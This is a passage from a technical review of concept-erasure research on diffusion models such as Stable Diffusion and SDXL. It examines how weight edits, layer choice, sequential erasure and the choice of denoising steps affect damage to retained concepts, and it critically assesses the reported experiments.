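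The calibrated version also used separate sets of permitted values for the two kinds of features that meet at a skip connection, because their ranges differ greatly. That probably made some of the weight changes smaller, so the improvement doesn't come only from the direction of the changes. But the result still shows that a model can work after 4-bit rounding if the errors largely cancel.

Some of the remaining changes altered the pictures without obvious damage. When Li and colleagues quantized Stable Diffusion in this way, its pictures looked much like the original model's, but a horse might face a different direction or a hat might have a different shape.

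### Correcting the errors during sampling

If errors accumulate, removing them during sampling should improve the final image. *Error Propagation Mechanisms and Compensation Strategies for Quantized Diffusion* tests this with a sampler that estimates the error from the two most recent steps and subtracts it from the latent. On SDXL, with 50 steps and 4 bits for both the weights and the numbers passed between layers, quantization raised FID from 16.6 to 20.6, and the correction lowered it to 18.1.

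The correction helped less in very short runs. With 8 bits, it raised the PSNR of SDXL-Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only a few steps, by 0.9 with four steps, 0.3 with three and 0.2 with two. PSNR measures pixel-level similarity, here to the unquantized model's images. One would expect this pattern if errors had less time to build up.

More steps don't always do more damage, though. In the same paper, a CIFAR-10 model with 4-bit weights and 6-bit layer outputs had an FID of 39.07 with 100 steps and 34.65 with 250. A shorter DDIM step multiplies the noise estimate by a smaller number, so each step adds less error.

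The correction's success is better evidence of accumulation than the theory behind it is. The theory ignores how the noise estimate responds to a change in the latent. Its formula for the total error also uses the inverses of the amplification factors, but working through the recursion gives the factors themselves. When the researchers used this formula to correct for all earlier steps on 8-bit SDXL, FID was 16.5, almost the same as the 16.6 without correction. The two-step version reached 16.0.

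Ryu, Salzmann and Javed (2026), in *Q-Drift*, found that predicting the error and subtracting it can make images much worse. They tested several corrections on SDXL with 3-bit weights and 4-bit layer outputs:

| Version of SDXL | FID |
|---|---|
| Not quantized | 17.20 |
| Quantized, no correction | 31.73 |
| PTQD | 31.51 |
| QNCD | 32.01 |
| D²-DPM, without added randomness | 74.28 |
| Q-Drift | 30.69 |

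This version of D²-DPM subtracts the average error for a given output, which is the best prediction of the error in terms of squared error. But this also makes the noise estimates less varied than the original model's, which Ryu and colleagues point to as a weakness of such corrections. They had to adapt D²-DPM to a sampler that adds no fresh noise, so they couldn't use part of its design. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a change only by the average size of its errors.

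Q-Drift multiplies each sampling step by a number slightly above 1, which depends on how unpredictable the quantization error is at that step. It isn't designed to recover the original model's images. It improved FID in all seven main tests, which covered six models. In one test on SDXL-Turbo, FID improved from 28.37 to 27.38, meaning the images were closer as a group to the reference images, but their LPIPS distance from the original model's images rose from 0.402 to 0.587.

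This evidence shows that small errors in the denoiser can build up into visible damage, but it may not fully carry over to erasure. The number of bits doesn't measure distance, so we can't use it to compare an erased model's weight change with 4-bit rounding. Unlike rounding, erasure also has a target, since it deliberately pushes the output for one prompt in a particular direction.

### Noise at different depths

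Wei and colleagues tested whether the location of a change matters when its size stays the same. To choose HOSE's limits for different layers, they injected identical Gaussian noise into the cross-attention modules at different depths of unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured the mean squared error in the final latent.

Noise in shallower layers, which run earlier in each call to the U-Net, caused larger errors than noise in deeper layers. Noise in the last four layers had a negligible effect. Wei and colleagues don't state how strong the noise was, so the test ranks the layers but doesn't show how much damage an edit of a given size would cause.

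Their explanation is that errors in shallow layers pass through more of the network. For a simplified U-Net whose layers form a single chain, they bound the output error within one denoising step by

$$E \le \sum_l \left(\prod_{k>l} L_k\right) e_l$$

where $e_l$ is the error that the edit introduces at layer $l$ and $L_k$ is the most that a later layer $k$ can enlarge an error. If every layer enlarged errors by 10%, an error with 15 layers still ahead of it would grow about fourfold, while one with three layers ahead would grow by a third.

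Skip connections in a real U-Net carry some shallow features almost directly to the end, so the network isn't a single chain of layers. Wei and colleagues therefore present the formula as an intuition. The experiment also measured the latent after the whole sampling run, so the errors it measured reflect amplification between steps as well as between layers.

HOSE uses the ranking to set its eigenvalue thresholds, where a lower threshold permits fewer directions. When the target is nudity or violence, the threshold is 0.05 times the layer's largest eigenvalue for the first five layers, 0.06 times for the sixth and 0.2 times for most of the rest. The last four layers also get 0.05. Noise in those layers did little harm, but Wei and colleagues did not want large changes so close to the output.

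Adding random noise to the weights can suggest which layers are sensitive, but not which concepts an erasure will damage. In the earlier example of a single cross-attention matrix, spillover from the trained edit is proportional to the cosine with the target, so the value of a concept with a cosine of 0.01 changes by 1% of the length of $r$, the change in the target's value. A random change to the matrix with the same total size would typically change every concept's value by about $1/\sqrt{768}$ of the length of $r$, or 4%. The noise therefore changes close neighbours less than the trained edit does, and unrelated concepts more.

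### Twelve erasures in a row

Lee and colleagues studied weight changes from erasure itself, in a setting where requests to erase concepts arrive one at a time, as they might in practice. They used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that comes with a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model and classifiers for 60 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object. Before any erasure, the model draws all 80 concepts with more than 98% accuracy, so later failures are unlikely to be weaknesses it already had.

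The researchers erased 12 styles in one experiment and 12 objects in another. After each erasure, they tested 12 styles and eight objects that they never erased. Prompts combined an object and a style, such as a cat in the style of Van Gogh. They reported accuracy separately for retained concepts of the same kind as the erased concepts and for those of the other kind.

The experiments tested concept ablation and SculpMem, a newer method that improves on concept ablation by using a mask that changes during training. Each method had a sequential and a simultaneous version. The sequential version started each erasure from the model produced by the previous one. The simultaneous version returned to the original model at every request and erased all the concepts requested so far together.

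Both methods worked well for the first concept. With sequential erasure, accuracy on retained concepts then dropped quickly for both objects and styles. SculpMem did better but also failed by the twelfth concept. In the examples for concept ablation, the final model no longer produced any meaningful images. The targets stayed erased throughout, but this means little at the end, when the model couldn't draw other concepts either.

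Simultaneous erasure preserved retained concepts much better. It also costs more, since each new request means repeating all the earlier erasures.

To explain the difference, Lee and colleagues measured parameter drift, the straight-line distance between the edited weights and the original ones. After one erasure, drift was similar for both approaches. As more concepts were erased, it rose steeply with sequential erasure but stayed at about the same level with simultaneous erasure.

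The number of training updates doesn't explain why sequential erasure drifts further. Lee and colleagues stopped training both versions once they had erased 99% of the targets. By the sixth concept, each version had used 2,100 updates, but the sequential model had still drifted considerably further.

They don't know what keeps drift low in simultaneous erasure, but another of their results suggests a possible explanation. When they trained different targets towards the same anchor, the weight changes were very similar. Simultaneous erasure may therefore use one shared change for several targets, whereas sequential erasure may keep adding similar changes. Wu and colleagues describe related interference between closed-form edits that share a replacement. They also criticise earlier work on repeated erasure for treating the damage as a single quantity without analysing its sources.

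The collapse isn't limited to one method or one model. Concept ablation also failed after only six celebrities, and so did ESD on SDXL.

### The Taylor bound

Lee and colleagues support the drift explanation with a bound on the retention loss $L$, which is the normal diffusion training loss on retained concepts. Let $\Delta$ be the total weight change. A second-order Taylor expansion around the original weights gives

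$$L(\theta+\Delta) - L(\theta) \approx \nabla L^T\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^T H\Delta$$

where the gradient $\nabla L$ describes the slope of the loss and the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, describes its curvature. The product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so the size of the change in loss is at most

$$\lVert\nabla L\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert H\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

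This bound leaves out higher-order terms, so it holds only where the expansion is accurate. It shows that a short enough edit is safe, but a long edit may be safe too, because the bound assumes that every edit points in the worst possible direction. Suppose the slope is zero and the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. An edit of length 1 raises the loss by 50 in the first direction and by 0.005 in the second, but the bound is 50 for both.

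Lee and colleagues checked the curvature by moving the U-Net's weights in random directions and measuring how much the gradient changed relative to the size of the move. This ratio was very small near the original weights and grew with distance. They conclude that the original model sits in a smooth basin, where small changes do little harm.

However, random directions can easily miss steep ones. Imagine a model with a million weights whose loss has a curvature of 100 in a single direction and none in the others. A typical random direction has only a thousandth of its length along the steep one, so this test would give a value of about 0.1 instead of 100. A trained edit's direction isn't random and could follow the steep one much more closely. The measured increase with distance is also a reason to distrust the expansion for heavily drifted models, the models it is supposed to explain.

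Another experiment kept the direction fixed and varied only the distance. Lee and colleagues mixed the original and the edited weights in different proportions:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{edited}}$$

As $\alpha$ rose from 0, images of the target at first looked the same. At a threshold that differed between concepts, the target suddenly disappeared, and the classifier's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 0%. Accuracy on retained concepts also changed abruptly. So even along a straight line, the effect on images isn't proportional to the distance, and the weights can move some way without visible loss before a small further change causes a large one.

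### Limiting the distance or the direction

If drift causes the damage, reducing it should help. Lee and colleagues tried three ways of doing this during sequential erasure:

- A penalty on the size of each new weight change. It measures the distance from the previous model, not from the original one, so many small changes can still add up.
- Selective fine-tuning, which updates only the weights that matter most for the erasure. It ranks them by the size of the gradient multiplied by the weight.
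- Model merging, which erases each concept separately from the original model, keeps the largest weight changes from each result and averages them.

All three methods reduced drift and improved accuracy on retained concepts, and merging performed best overall. This is stronger evidence than the original correlation because the researchers deliberately reduced the drift. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the drift's size, since selective fine-tuning and merging also affect which weights change and in what direction.

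Retained concepts recovered less if they were of the same kind as the targets. For example, after training erased some styles, other styles remained less accurate than objects. Limiting the total distance the weights move doesn't specify which nearby concepts the training should leave intact.

Gradient projection addresses this problem. A language model first suggests concepts related to the target, and the method keeps those with similar text vectors. Let the columns of $C$ be these vectors. Before each update of $W_K$ and $W_V$, the method removes the part of the gradient $g$ that would affect them:

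$$g' = \left(I - C(C^TC)^{-1}C^T\right)g$$

This is the same idea as null-space projection in closed-form editing, but it acts on every training update instead of on one final edit.

Gradient projection gave the highest accuracy on retained styles when styles were erased, and on retained objects when objects were erased. When objects were erased, it did slightly worse on styles than merging and selective fine-tuning. Combining projection with these methods improved results further. In the SDXL test, merging did better than projection alone, and the two together did better still. The size and direction of the weight change both seem to matter, but projection may also change the size, so the comparison doesn't fully separate their effects.

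Research on data unlearning, which removes the influence of individual training images but keeps the concepts they show, provides similar evidence. In *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-Based Regularization*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026) deleted 50 images one after another from a model of celebrity faces, using the same number of main training updates per request for every method. Continuing to train only on the retained images barely removed the targets, and FID ended at 20. NegGrad removed the targets most thoroughly, but FID ended at 441. Equal amounts of training thus led to very different damage, though the weights may also have moved different distances.

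Their own method controls the direction of changes in the denoiser's output. After each deletion, it records the direction in which the output has moved on a few fixed noisy inputs. During later deletions, it penalises only movement back along that direction, so the output can still move further the same way or sideways. On the face model, average FID was 25.5, compared with 31.5 for ReTrack, the method it builds on, and similarity to the deleted images was slightly lower. Each method was run only three times, with FID standard deviations of 9.5 and 6.2, so the improvement could be due to chance.

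## Experiments on where in the U-Net concepts are stored and edited

If a U-Net stored each concept in its own small set of weights, editing those weights could remove the concept without affecting anything else. Some researchers have searched for such weights, while others have trained different groups of layers and compared the side effects.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a way to find out which parts of a network carry a piece of information. Researchers first used it on language models, where it traced facts to a few neighbouring layers. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it to Stable Diffusion. For the prompt "a dog in the style of Van Gogh", it works like this:

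1. Generate an image normally and record each layer's activations (the numbers it outputs) at every denoising step.
2. Add random noise to the word vectors for "Van Gogh" and generate the image again. The style disappears.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but at every step replace one layer's activations with those from the normal run.
4. Check whether the style has returned. If it has, the layer counts as causal for style.

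Finally, Basu and colleagues calculated the CLIP score between the new image and the original prompt. They set the passing score using people's judgements on ten prompts per attribute. They tested each of the U-Net's 70 layers with 560 prompts for style, 560 for colour and 168 for objects, plus a set for actions.

Causal layers were spread throughout the U-Net, most densely in its upsampling half, and they differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer could restore style but not objects, colours or actions, while a cross-attention layer in the middle could restore only actions. Otherwise cross-attention mattered little, and much of the information seemed to be in residual blocks and self-attention layers. In the text encoder, by contrast, only the first self-attention layer was causal, at the last token of the subject, for all four attributes. Basu and colleagues concluded that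 it is hard to edit one concept in the U-Net without disturbing others.

However, a layer that can restore a concept doesn't necessarily store it. The U-Net's first self-attention layer comes before its first cross-attention layer, so the prompt hasn't yet reached it within a denoising step. Its activations can reflect Van Gogh's style only because the latent already does. Copying them from the normal run brings in part of a picture that the whole network helped make. Another of the 2023 experiments supports this reading, because restoring certain layers brought back nearly the original image even when the researchers had added noise to the text vectors of the entire prompt. Some layers may count as causal just because a lot of the image passes through them.

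### Newer models and a different test

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on more models. In SDXL, only about 5% of the U-Net's layers were causal. In DeepFloyd, no U-Net layer had a strong effect.

The single causal state in the text encoder didn't appear in every model either. It appeared in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, which each use one CLIP encoder, but not in SDXL, which combines two, or in DeepFloyd, which uses a T5 encoder. The researchers concluded that such a state arises only when a model uses a CLIP encoder by itself. With so few models, other differences between them could also explain the pattern.

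Another test, LocoGen, was developed because tracing worked so unevenly. It gives most cross-attention layers the full prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and gives a few adjacent layers a prompt without the artist, such as "a painting". If the style disappears from the image, those few layers control the style.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two adjacent layers were enough to control style, and a different pair controlled objects. In SDXL, three of the 70 cross-attention layers controlled style and five controlled objects. Five people looked at 132 pairs of images and confirmed the intended change in 93% of cases. DeepFloyd was again the exception, because its controlling layers varied with the prompt. For example, different layers controlled "the British monarch" and "the President of the United States".

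This is consistent with the dispersed pattern from causal tracing, because the two tests measure different things. Causal tracing identifies layers that can restore a concept, while LocoGen identifies layers that must receive the concept in the text prompt for it to appear in the image. The words "Van Gogh" may affect the image mainly through two layers, while the weights that produce swirling brushstrokes are in many others. LocoGen can't detect those weights because it only searches cross-attention layers.

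### ESD-x and ESD-u

Gandikota and colleagues had a simpler reason for training cross-attention separately from the rest of the U-Net. They compared two similar pictures of a car, made from different prompts. Self-attention contributed to the car's features whether or not the prompt contained the word "car", but the contribution of cross-attention depended on the word.

An edit outside cross-attention should affect more prompts than an edit within it. A cross-attention edit can change the keys and values a lot for "Van Gogh" and less for "Monet", but residual blocks and self-attention layers don't receive the text vectors. If an edit makes one of those layers suppress swirling brushstrokes, it will also suppress them in a Monet and in pictures whose prompts name no artist. In the first denoising step, the layers before the first cross-attention layer get identical input for every prompt with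 the same seed, so no edit to them can single out one prompt.

The example pictures fit this account. Erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u, which trains everything except cross-attention, also removed parts of his style from images in other artists' styles. ESD-x, which trains only cross-attention, hardly changed those images.

Gandikota and colleagues measured interference between styles only for ESD-x. Besides computing LPIPS distances, they showed 13 people five real works by an artist and one additional image, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made that image.

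| Further image | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real work by the artist | 3.85 |
| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Original Stable Diffusion, imitating the artist | 3.21 |
| ESD-x with this artist erased | 1.12 |
| ESD-x with another artist erased | 2.92 |
| SLD steering away from another artist | 2.50 |

Erasing one artist with ESD-x lowered the ratings for other artists from 3.21 to 2.92, a small drop that is probably not due to chance. The study has no rating for ESD-u, so it can't show how much damage the choice of layers prevented.

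For nudity, Gandikota and colleagues wanted the wider effect. People often get nude images from prompts that don't mention nudity, and an edit tied to the word would miss these. They tested this on I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. They ran both versions at $\eta = 3$, with "nudity" as the only target, and measured the share of images that automatic classifiers flagged as inappropriate:

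| I2P category | Original | ESD-x | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| Shocking | 52% | 46% | 32% |
| Violence | 43% | 41% | 34% |

ESD-u had a larger effect in all three categories, including the two that are not mainly about nudity. Some shocking or violent images may also contain nudity, so more thorough erasure of nudity may explain part of the difference. But the figures are also consistent with ESD-u's edits spreading further. That is welcome in these categories, though it could also alter harmless pictures of people.

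The evidence on objects is mixed. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase one of ten object classes, a classifier's accuracy on the other nine fell from 78% to 63% on average, and to 49% when the erased class was "French horn". They give no matching figures for ESD-x. Lu and colleagues tested both versions and found almost no difference, but their classifiers only checked which concept an image showed, so they could have missed the loss of some brushwork in a still recognisable Monet.

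### Forget-Me-Not

*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared training only the cross-attention layers with training the whole U-Net. The method reduces the attention weights from image positions to the target's text vectors. The loss is the sum of $\lVert a\rVert^2$ over all cross-attention layers, where $a$ is the map of these weights in one layer. Erasing some concepts takes as few as 35 updates.

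Zhang and colleagues kept all settings the same except the number of updates. Both versions could remove the target, but training the whole U-Net tended to ruin the model's images after fewer updates. When the target was "broccoli", the model sometimes collapsed before it forgot the concept. They show this in pictures and give no scores.

This suggests that cross-attention is the safer place to train, but the number of trained weights differs too. If every trained weight moves about equally far in one update, training ten times as many weights makes parameter drift about three times as large. Training the whole U-Net with a smaller learning rate might have removed some of the difference.

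The loss may also favour training only the cross-attention layers. Attention depends on the match between text keys and image queries, so training all the weights can lower the loss by distorting the image features used to compute the queries. All prompts share the weights that produce those features.

### Sparse weights

Limiting edits to cross-attention doesn't protect similar concepts. In the EMMA benchmark by Wei and colleagues, for example, models had trouble drawing motorbikes after "bicycle" was erased. Narrower edits might do less harm, and one way to narrow them is to make them sparse.

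The word "sparse" can describe the edit, meaning that few weights change, or the edited matrix, meaning that most of its weights are zero. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, use the second kind. Their method, SPACE, adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights to UCE's loss for the key and value matrices:

$$J(W) = L_{\text{UCE}}(W) + \lambda\sum_{i,j}|w_{ij}|$$

The penalty rules out UCE's one-step solution, so SPACE repeats two operations, usually 1,000 times. It takes a gradient step on UCE's loss, then moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount. Any weight that would cross zero becomes zero. If the amount is 0.1, a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.2 and a weight of 0.05 becomes 0.

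In SDXL, SPACE sets 80% to 90% of these weights to zero, which is a large edit. If the original weights had a normal distribution with mean zero, removing the 80% smallest in magnitude would change the matrix by 59% of its original norm, before any change to the remaining weights.

Novello and Tonello designed SPACE because UCE and similar closed-form methods erase styles poorly in SDXL. They erased Van Gogh's style and used CLIP to check how often images still showed each of several styles:

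| Method | Van Gogh (erased) | Monet | Picasso | Hokusai | Warhol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SDXL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| UCE | 86% | 94% | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| Concept ablation | 76% | 88% | 82% | 100% | 92% |
| SPACE | 72% | 88% | 58% | 100% | 74% |

UCE preserved the other styles largely because it erased so little of Van Gogh's. Concept ablation is a fairer comparison because it erased nearly as much of Van Gogh's style as SPACE did, and it did much less damage to Picasso's and Warhol's. The damage from SPACE also varied oddly. When Novello and Tonello erased Monet along with Van Gogh, Picasso's style survived in 92% of images.

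SPACE did better on nudity. On 142 I2P prompts, Juggernaut-XL, a model based on SDXL, produced 78 images with nudity. UCE reduced this to 55 and the mildest version of SPACE to 48. Both had a KID of 0.004 on harmless prompts, so by this measure SPACE's extra erasure did no further harm to images from those prompts. A much larger penalty cut the number of images with nudity to 19 but raised KID to 0.011.

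In SDXL, too much sparsity also erased concepts that the researchers wanted to keep. Even at a suitable level of sparsity, the number of zeros levelled off early, and the protected concepts needed further iterations to recover. Sparse weights can make closed-form erasure stronger in large models, but these tests don't show that sparsity reduces side effects.

### Edits to a few layers or features

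LocoEdit, which Basu and colleagues built on LocoGen, is the closest to a localized edit in these experiments. It changes the key and value matrices only in the layers that LocoGen identifies. It removed styles and objects from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, OpenJourney (a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion) and SDXL, and the researchers report that it worked better than updating all the layers. However, their main measure was the CLIP score for the edited concept, which can't measure damage to neighbouring concepts.

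They also tried an even narrower intervention in the controlling layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They ranked the 1,280 outputs of the key and value matrices by how differently each responded to prompts with and without a style, then switched off the top 50 or 100. Switching off more outputs removed more of the style but made the images worse. The researchers suspect that these outputs also carry information about other visual attributes. If so, even an edit confined to a small part of the network can affect many concepts.

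*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) gives more direct evidence on side effects, though its denoisers are transformers instead of U-Nets. It compares fine-tuning five selected blocks with fine-tuning the full model. After 200 updates, both removed the target about equally well, but fine-tuning only the selected blocks better preserved surrounding concepts and gave a better FID. This could be because the concept is stored in those blocks or because fewer weights were changed, so a fair test of the location would need to include fine-tuning five other blocks.

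Two recent methods select features instead of whole layers. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, one feature would stand for "Van Gogh" and another for "dog". *PEAK* (2026) uses the features to guide changes to the model's weights, suppressing those for the target and limiting changes to the rest. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) gives each cross-attention block pairs of inputs and desired outputs, some for the target and some for other concepts, and trains it with the loss

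$$L_{\text{edit}} = L_{\text{target}} + \lambda L_{\text{other}}$$

The second part is a retain term for a single block. The weight $\lambda$ has to be tuned separately for nudity, styles and objects, so there is still a trade-off between erasing a concept and protecting others, even after the concept's features are found.

*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* similarly argues that limiting erasure to one region of the image doesn't determine what is preserved, and that removing one fine-grained concept can still weaken neighbouring concepts.

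### Does tracing show where to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection to using causal tracing to choose layers for editing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they tested the idea on GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers. They traced 652 facts that the model reproduced correctly, then used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing one layer at a time. Their main score measured how much the probability of the new answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

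Edits did not tend to work better in the layers where tracing found the fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

One reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation between layers for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues report that the finding also holds for other editing methods and other measures of success. One of their measures checks whether an edit changes answers about similar subjects, which is the language-model counterpart of damage to neighbouring concepts.

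Diffusion models show a similar mismatch between where tracing locates concepts and where edits work. Causal tracing found that the U-Net's cross-attention layers mattered little, yet ESD-x and UCE erase concepts by changing exactly those layers. An edit there can block or redirect the text's influence before it reaches the weights that generate the concept. In DeepFloyd, by contrast, LocoGen found the controlling layers, but closed-form edits to them with LocoEdit failed. LocoEdit changes the layers' response to the subject's last token, but T5, DeepFloyd's text encoder, also puts important information in later tokens.

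Tracing did predict which edits would work in Stable Diffusion's text encoder, where Basu and colleagues could remove concepts by editing the one layer it identified as causal but not by editing the other 11. This result doesn't show whether the successful edit was also the one with the fewest side effects.

Research on memorised images raises doubts about whether a concept is always stored in a single place. *Finding NeMo* (2024) traced copies of individual training images to a few neurons in Stable Diffusion and found that removing these neurons prevented the copying with little loss of general performance. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) showed that the model could still reproduce such images when given other text vectors, found by search. It also found that different methods identified different weights for the same image, and that different text vectors could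 produce the same image through different activations. A concept such as "dog" covers far more images and prompts than one memorised photograph, so it seems even less likely to have a single location, though the *Finding Dori* experiments didn't test this.

The damage an edit does also depends on how the rest of the network responds to it. In the HOSE experiments by Wei and colleagues, for example, the same amount of noise did more harm in shallow cross-attention layers than in deep ones. Researchers could test whether tracing identifies safe places to edit by editing each layer just enough to remove the target equally often, then comparing accuracy on neighbouring concepts. Without matching the strength of erasure, a layer can look safe simply because editing it removes little of the target.

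## Experiments on which denoising steps are trained

Besides choosing which weights to change, researchers can choose which denoising steps to train on. Early steps mostly determine an image's layout and late steps mostly add detail, so training only on late steps might remove a concept without disturbing the layout of other images. But the U-Net uses the same weights at every step, so training on some steps can change its output at the others.

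### Why layout comes before detail

*Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* explains this order in terms of spatial frequencies. Low frequencies are coarse patterns that vary slowly across an image, such as a dark shape against a bright sky. High frequencies are fine patterns, such as fur. In natural images, low frequencies are much stronger on average, while the added noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so increasing noise hides fine patterns before coarse ones. Generation reverses this process and recovers coarse patterns first.

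For a pattern with average power $S$, the best linear estimate from a noisy image keeps this share of what it sees:

$$H = \frac{\text{SNR}}{1+\text{SNR}},\qquad \text{SNR} = \frac{a_t}{1-a_t}\,S$$

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, and $a_t$ rises from almost 0 to almost 1 during generation. Suppose a coarse pattern has a power of 100 and a fine one has a power of 1. When $a_t$ is 0.05, $H$ is 0.84 for the coarse pattern and 0.05 for the fine one. When $a_t$ reaches 0.5, $H$ is 0.99 for the coarse pattern and 0.50 for the fine one.

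The researchers go further for erasure, arguing that early steps can't change a concept's defining details, so training those steps can only lower the loss by distorting the layout. However, the derivation doesn't show that a concept such as nudity consists of fine detail, and one of their experiments suggests otherwise. They generated images from the prompt "naked woman" in 50 steps and switched to the empty prompt partway through. Even when they switched after five steps, the result could show explicit nudity. The first few steps can evidently put enough of the concept into the latent for the remaining steps to complete it without the prompt.

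### Training ESD on part of the run

The same researchers tested their idea by using ESD to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, training on different parts of the denoising run. They counted how many of the 575 nude regions in the original model's images disappeared, and measured how often an automated search for adversarial prompts could bring nudity back.

| Steps trained | Nudity removed | Successful attacks | FID | Training time |
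|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.2% | 73.7% | 15.4 | 2,557 s |
| Last 70% | 85.9% | 80.9% | 15.2 | 2,072 s |
| First 70% | 90.4% | 57.7% | 69.7 | 1,355 s |

An FID of 69.7 means the model's ordinary images had broken down. The researchers attribute this to training on early steps, but the comparison doesn't establish that. In a 50-step run, the first 70% covers steps 1 to 35 and the last 70% covers steps 16 to 50, so both versions train on steps 16 to 35. Training on all 50 steps includes steps 1 to 15 too, yet it gives almost the same FID as training on the last 70%. Training on the earliest steps is therefore not enough to cause the collapse.

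One possible cause is that training fewer steps gives each one more updates. If 1,000 updates fall evenly on 50 steps, each step gets 20, but if they fall on 35 steps, each gets about 29. This 43% increase seems small for such a large change in FID, but Lee and colleagues found that damage can appear suddenly once the weights have moved far enough.

Another possibility is that training on the late steps normally limits the damage. ESD's target pushes the model away from nudity but still ties it to a sensible noise estimate at every trained step. When training leaves out the last 15 steps, updates made for earlier steps can degrade the estimates there, and no part of the loss corrects them. To test this, one could generate images with the collapsed model for the first 35 steps and the original model for the last 15. If the images recovered, the damage would lie mainly in the late steps.

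Late-only training also seems to have made fewer updates than full training. ESD generates each training latent from pure noise, so an update on a late step takes longer than one on an early step. Late-only training should therefore be slower per update, yet it finished in 19% less time.

The researchers' own method, Key Step Concept Unlearning (KSCU), gives a different pattern. Like ESD, it pushes the estimate for the target away from the concept, but it also trains on varied wordings of the prompt, adds a small loss for the empty prompt and works through the denoising steps in order.

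| Steps trained with KSCU | Nudity removed | FID |
|---|---|---|
| First 70% | 91.1% | 15.6 |
| First 80% | 92.1% | 14.1 |
| Last 60% | 79.7% | 15.7 |
| Last 70% | 96.5% | 14.1 |
| Last 80% | 96.1% | 14.3 |
| All | 96.0% | 18.8 |

Training KSCU on the first 70% of denoising steps caused no collapse, and training on the first 80% gave the same FID as training on the last 70%. Training on all steps gave the worst FID, although it had been almost harmless with ESD. The all-steps run took 43% longer than the run on the last 70%, but extra training alone doesn't explain its result, because training on the last 70% for about as long, with 1,000 updates, gave an FID of only 14.5.

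The order in which steps are trained matters somewhat. KSCU repeatedly passes through a range of steps from early to late, and the start of the range gradually moves later. The researchers argue that random order wastes updates, because changing an early step after correcting a late one leads to different latents, and the model may never again reach the latent on which it learned the late correction. Random order lowered nudity removal from 96.5% to 92.9% and raised FID from 14.1 to 14.9. Repeating a fixed range raised FID to 15.7. These effects are far too small to explain the ESD collapse by themselves.

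The evidence suggests that training on later steps brings a modest improvement. Adding KSCU's choice and order of steps to ESD lowered FID from 15.4 to 15.0 and slightly increased nudity removal. The same change lowered FID from 19.8 to 17.5 for EraseDiff and from 18.1 to 15.2 for another method, Scissorhands, but both then removed about one percentage point less nudity.

### Keeping the early steps with ANT

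*Set You Straight* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) begins by examining the role of different denoising steps without changing any weights. The researchers started generating an image with normal guidance, then reversed the guidance to push the image away from the prompt. In a 50-step run, reversing after five steps destroyed the image's structure, while reversing after 25 changed only fine details. Reversing after 15 kept the picture natural but changed attributes of the person, for example from a doctor to a fashion model or from a man to a woman.

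Their erasure method, ANT, trains the model to behave in a similar way. For the target prompt, its training target is

$$e_{\text{target}} = e_{\text{orig}}(\text{empty prompt}) \pm \eta\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the noise estimates with and without the prompt. The sign is plus in early steps, so the model still moves towards the concept and forms a plausible layout. It is minus in later steps, which gives ESD's target. Two further parts of the loss keep the empty-prompt estimate at its original value, one for early steps and one for late steps. Each update uses one timestep from each part of the run, so training to erase always goes together with training to preserve.

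Li and colleagues tested the parts of this loss by erasing 100 celebrities and measuring how often a face classifier recognised 100 others. With the original model, the classifier recognised the targets 96.5% of the time and the retained celebrities 93.9% of the time.

| Training loss | Targets recognised | Retained celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Erase at all steps | 1.9% | 77.9% |
| Erase at late steps only | 3.1% | 80.9% |
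| Also preserve early estimates for the targets | 9.1% | 85.5% |
| Also preserve the empty prompt | 4.3% | 88.1% |

Leaving the early steps out of the erasure loss recovered only three points. Li and colleagues conclude that training on late steps still disturbed the early ones, probably, they suspect, because the steps share weights. Adding the preservation term supports this, since the term covers only prompts for the erased celebrities but also improved images of other celebrities. Weaker erasure may explain part of that gain, because recognition of the erased celebrities tripled. The complete loss is a fairer comparison with late-only erasure, because it removed the erased celebrities almost as well and scored seven points higher on preservation.

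This experiment trained a small adapter for each celebrity instead of fine-tuning the whole U-Net. It then merged the adapters into the cross-attention layers using MACE's closed-form procedure, which has its own retain term. With MACE's original training loss, recognition of retained celebrities was 84.6% at the same level of erasure, so ANT's loss added 3.5 points to a method that already protected retained concepts.

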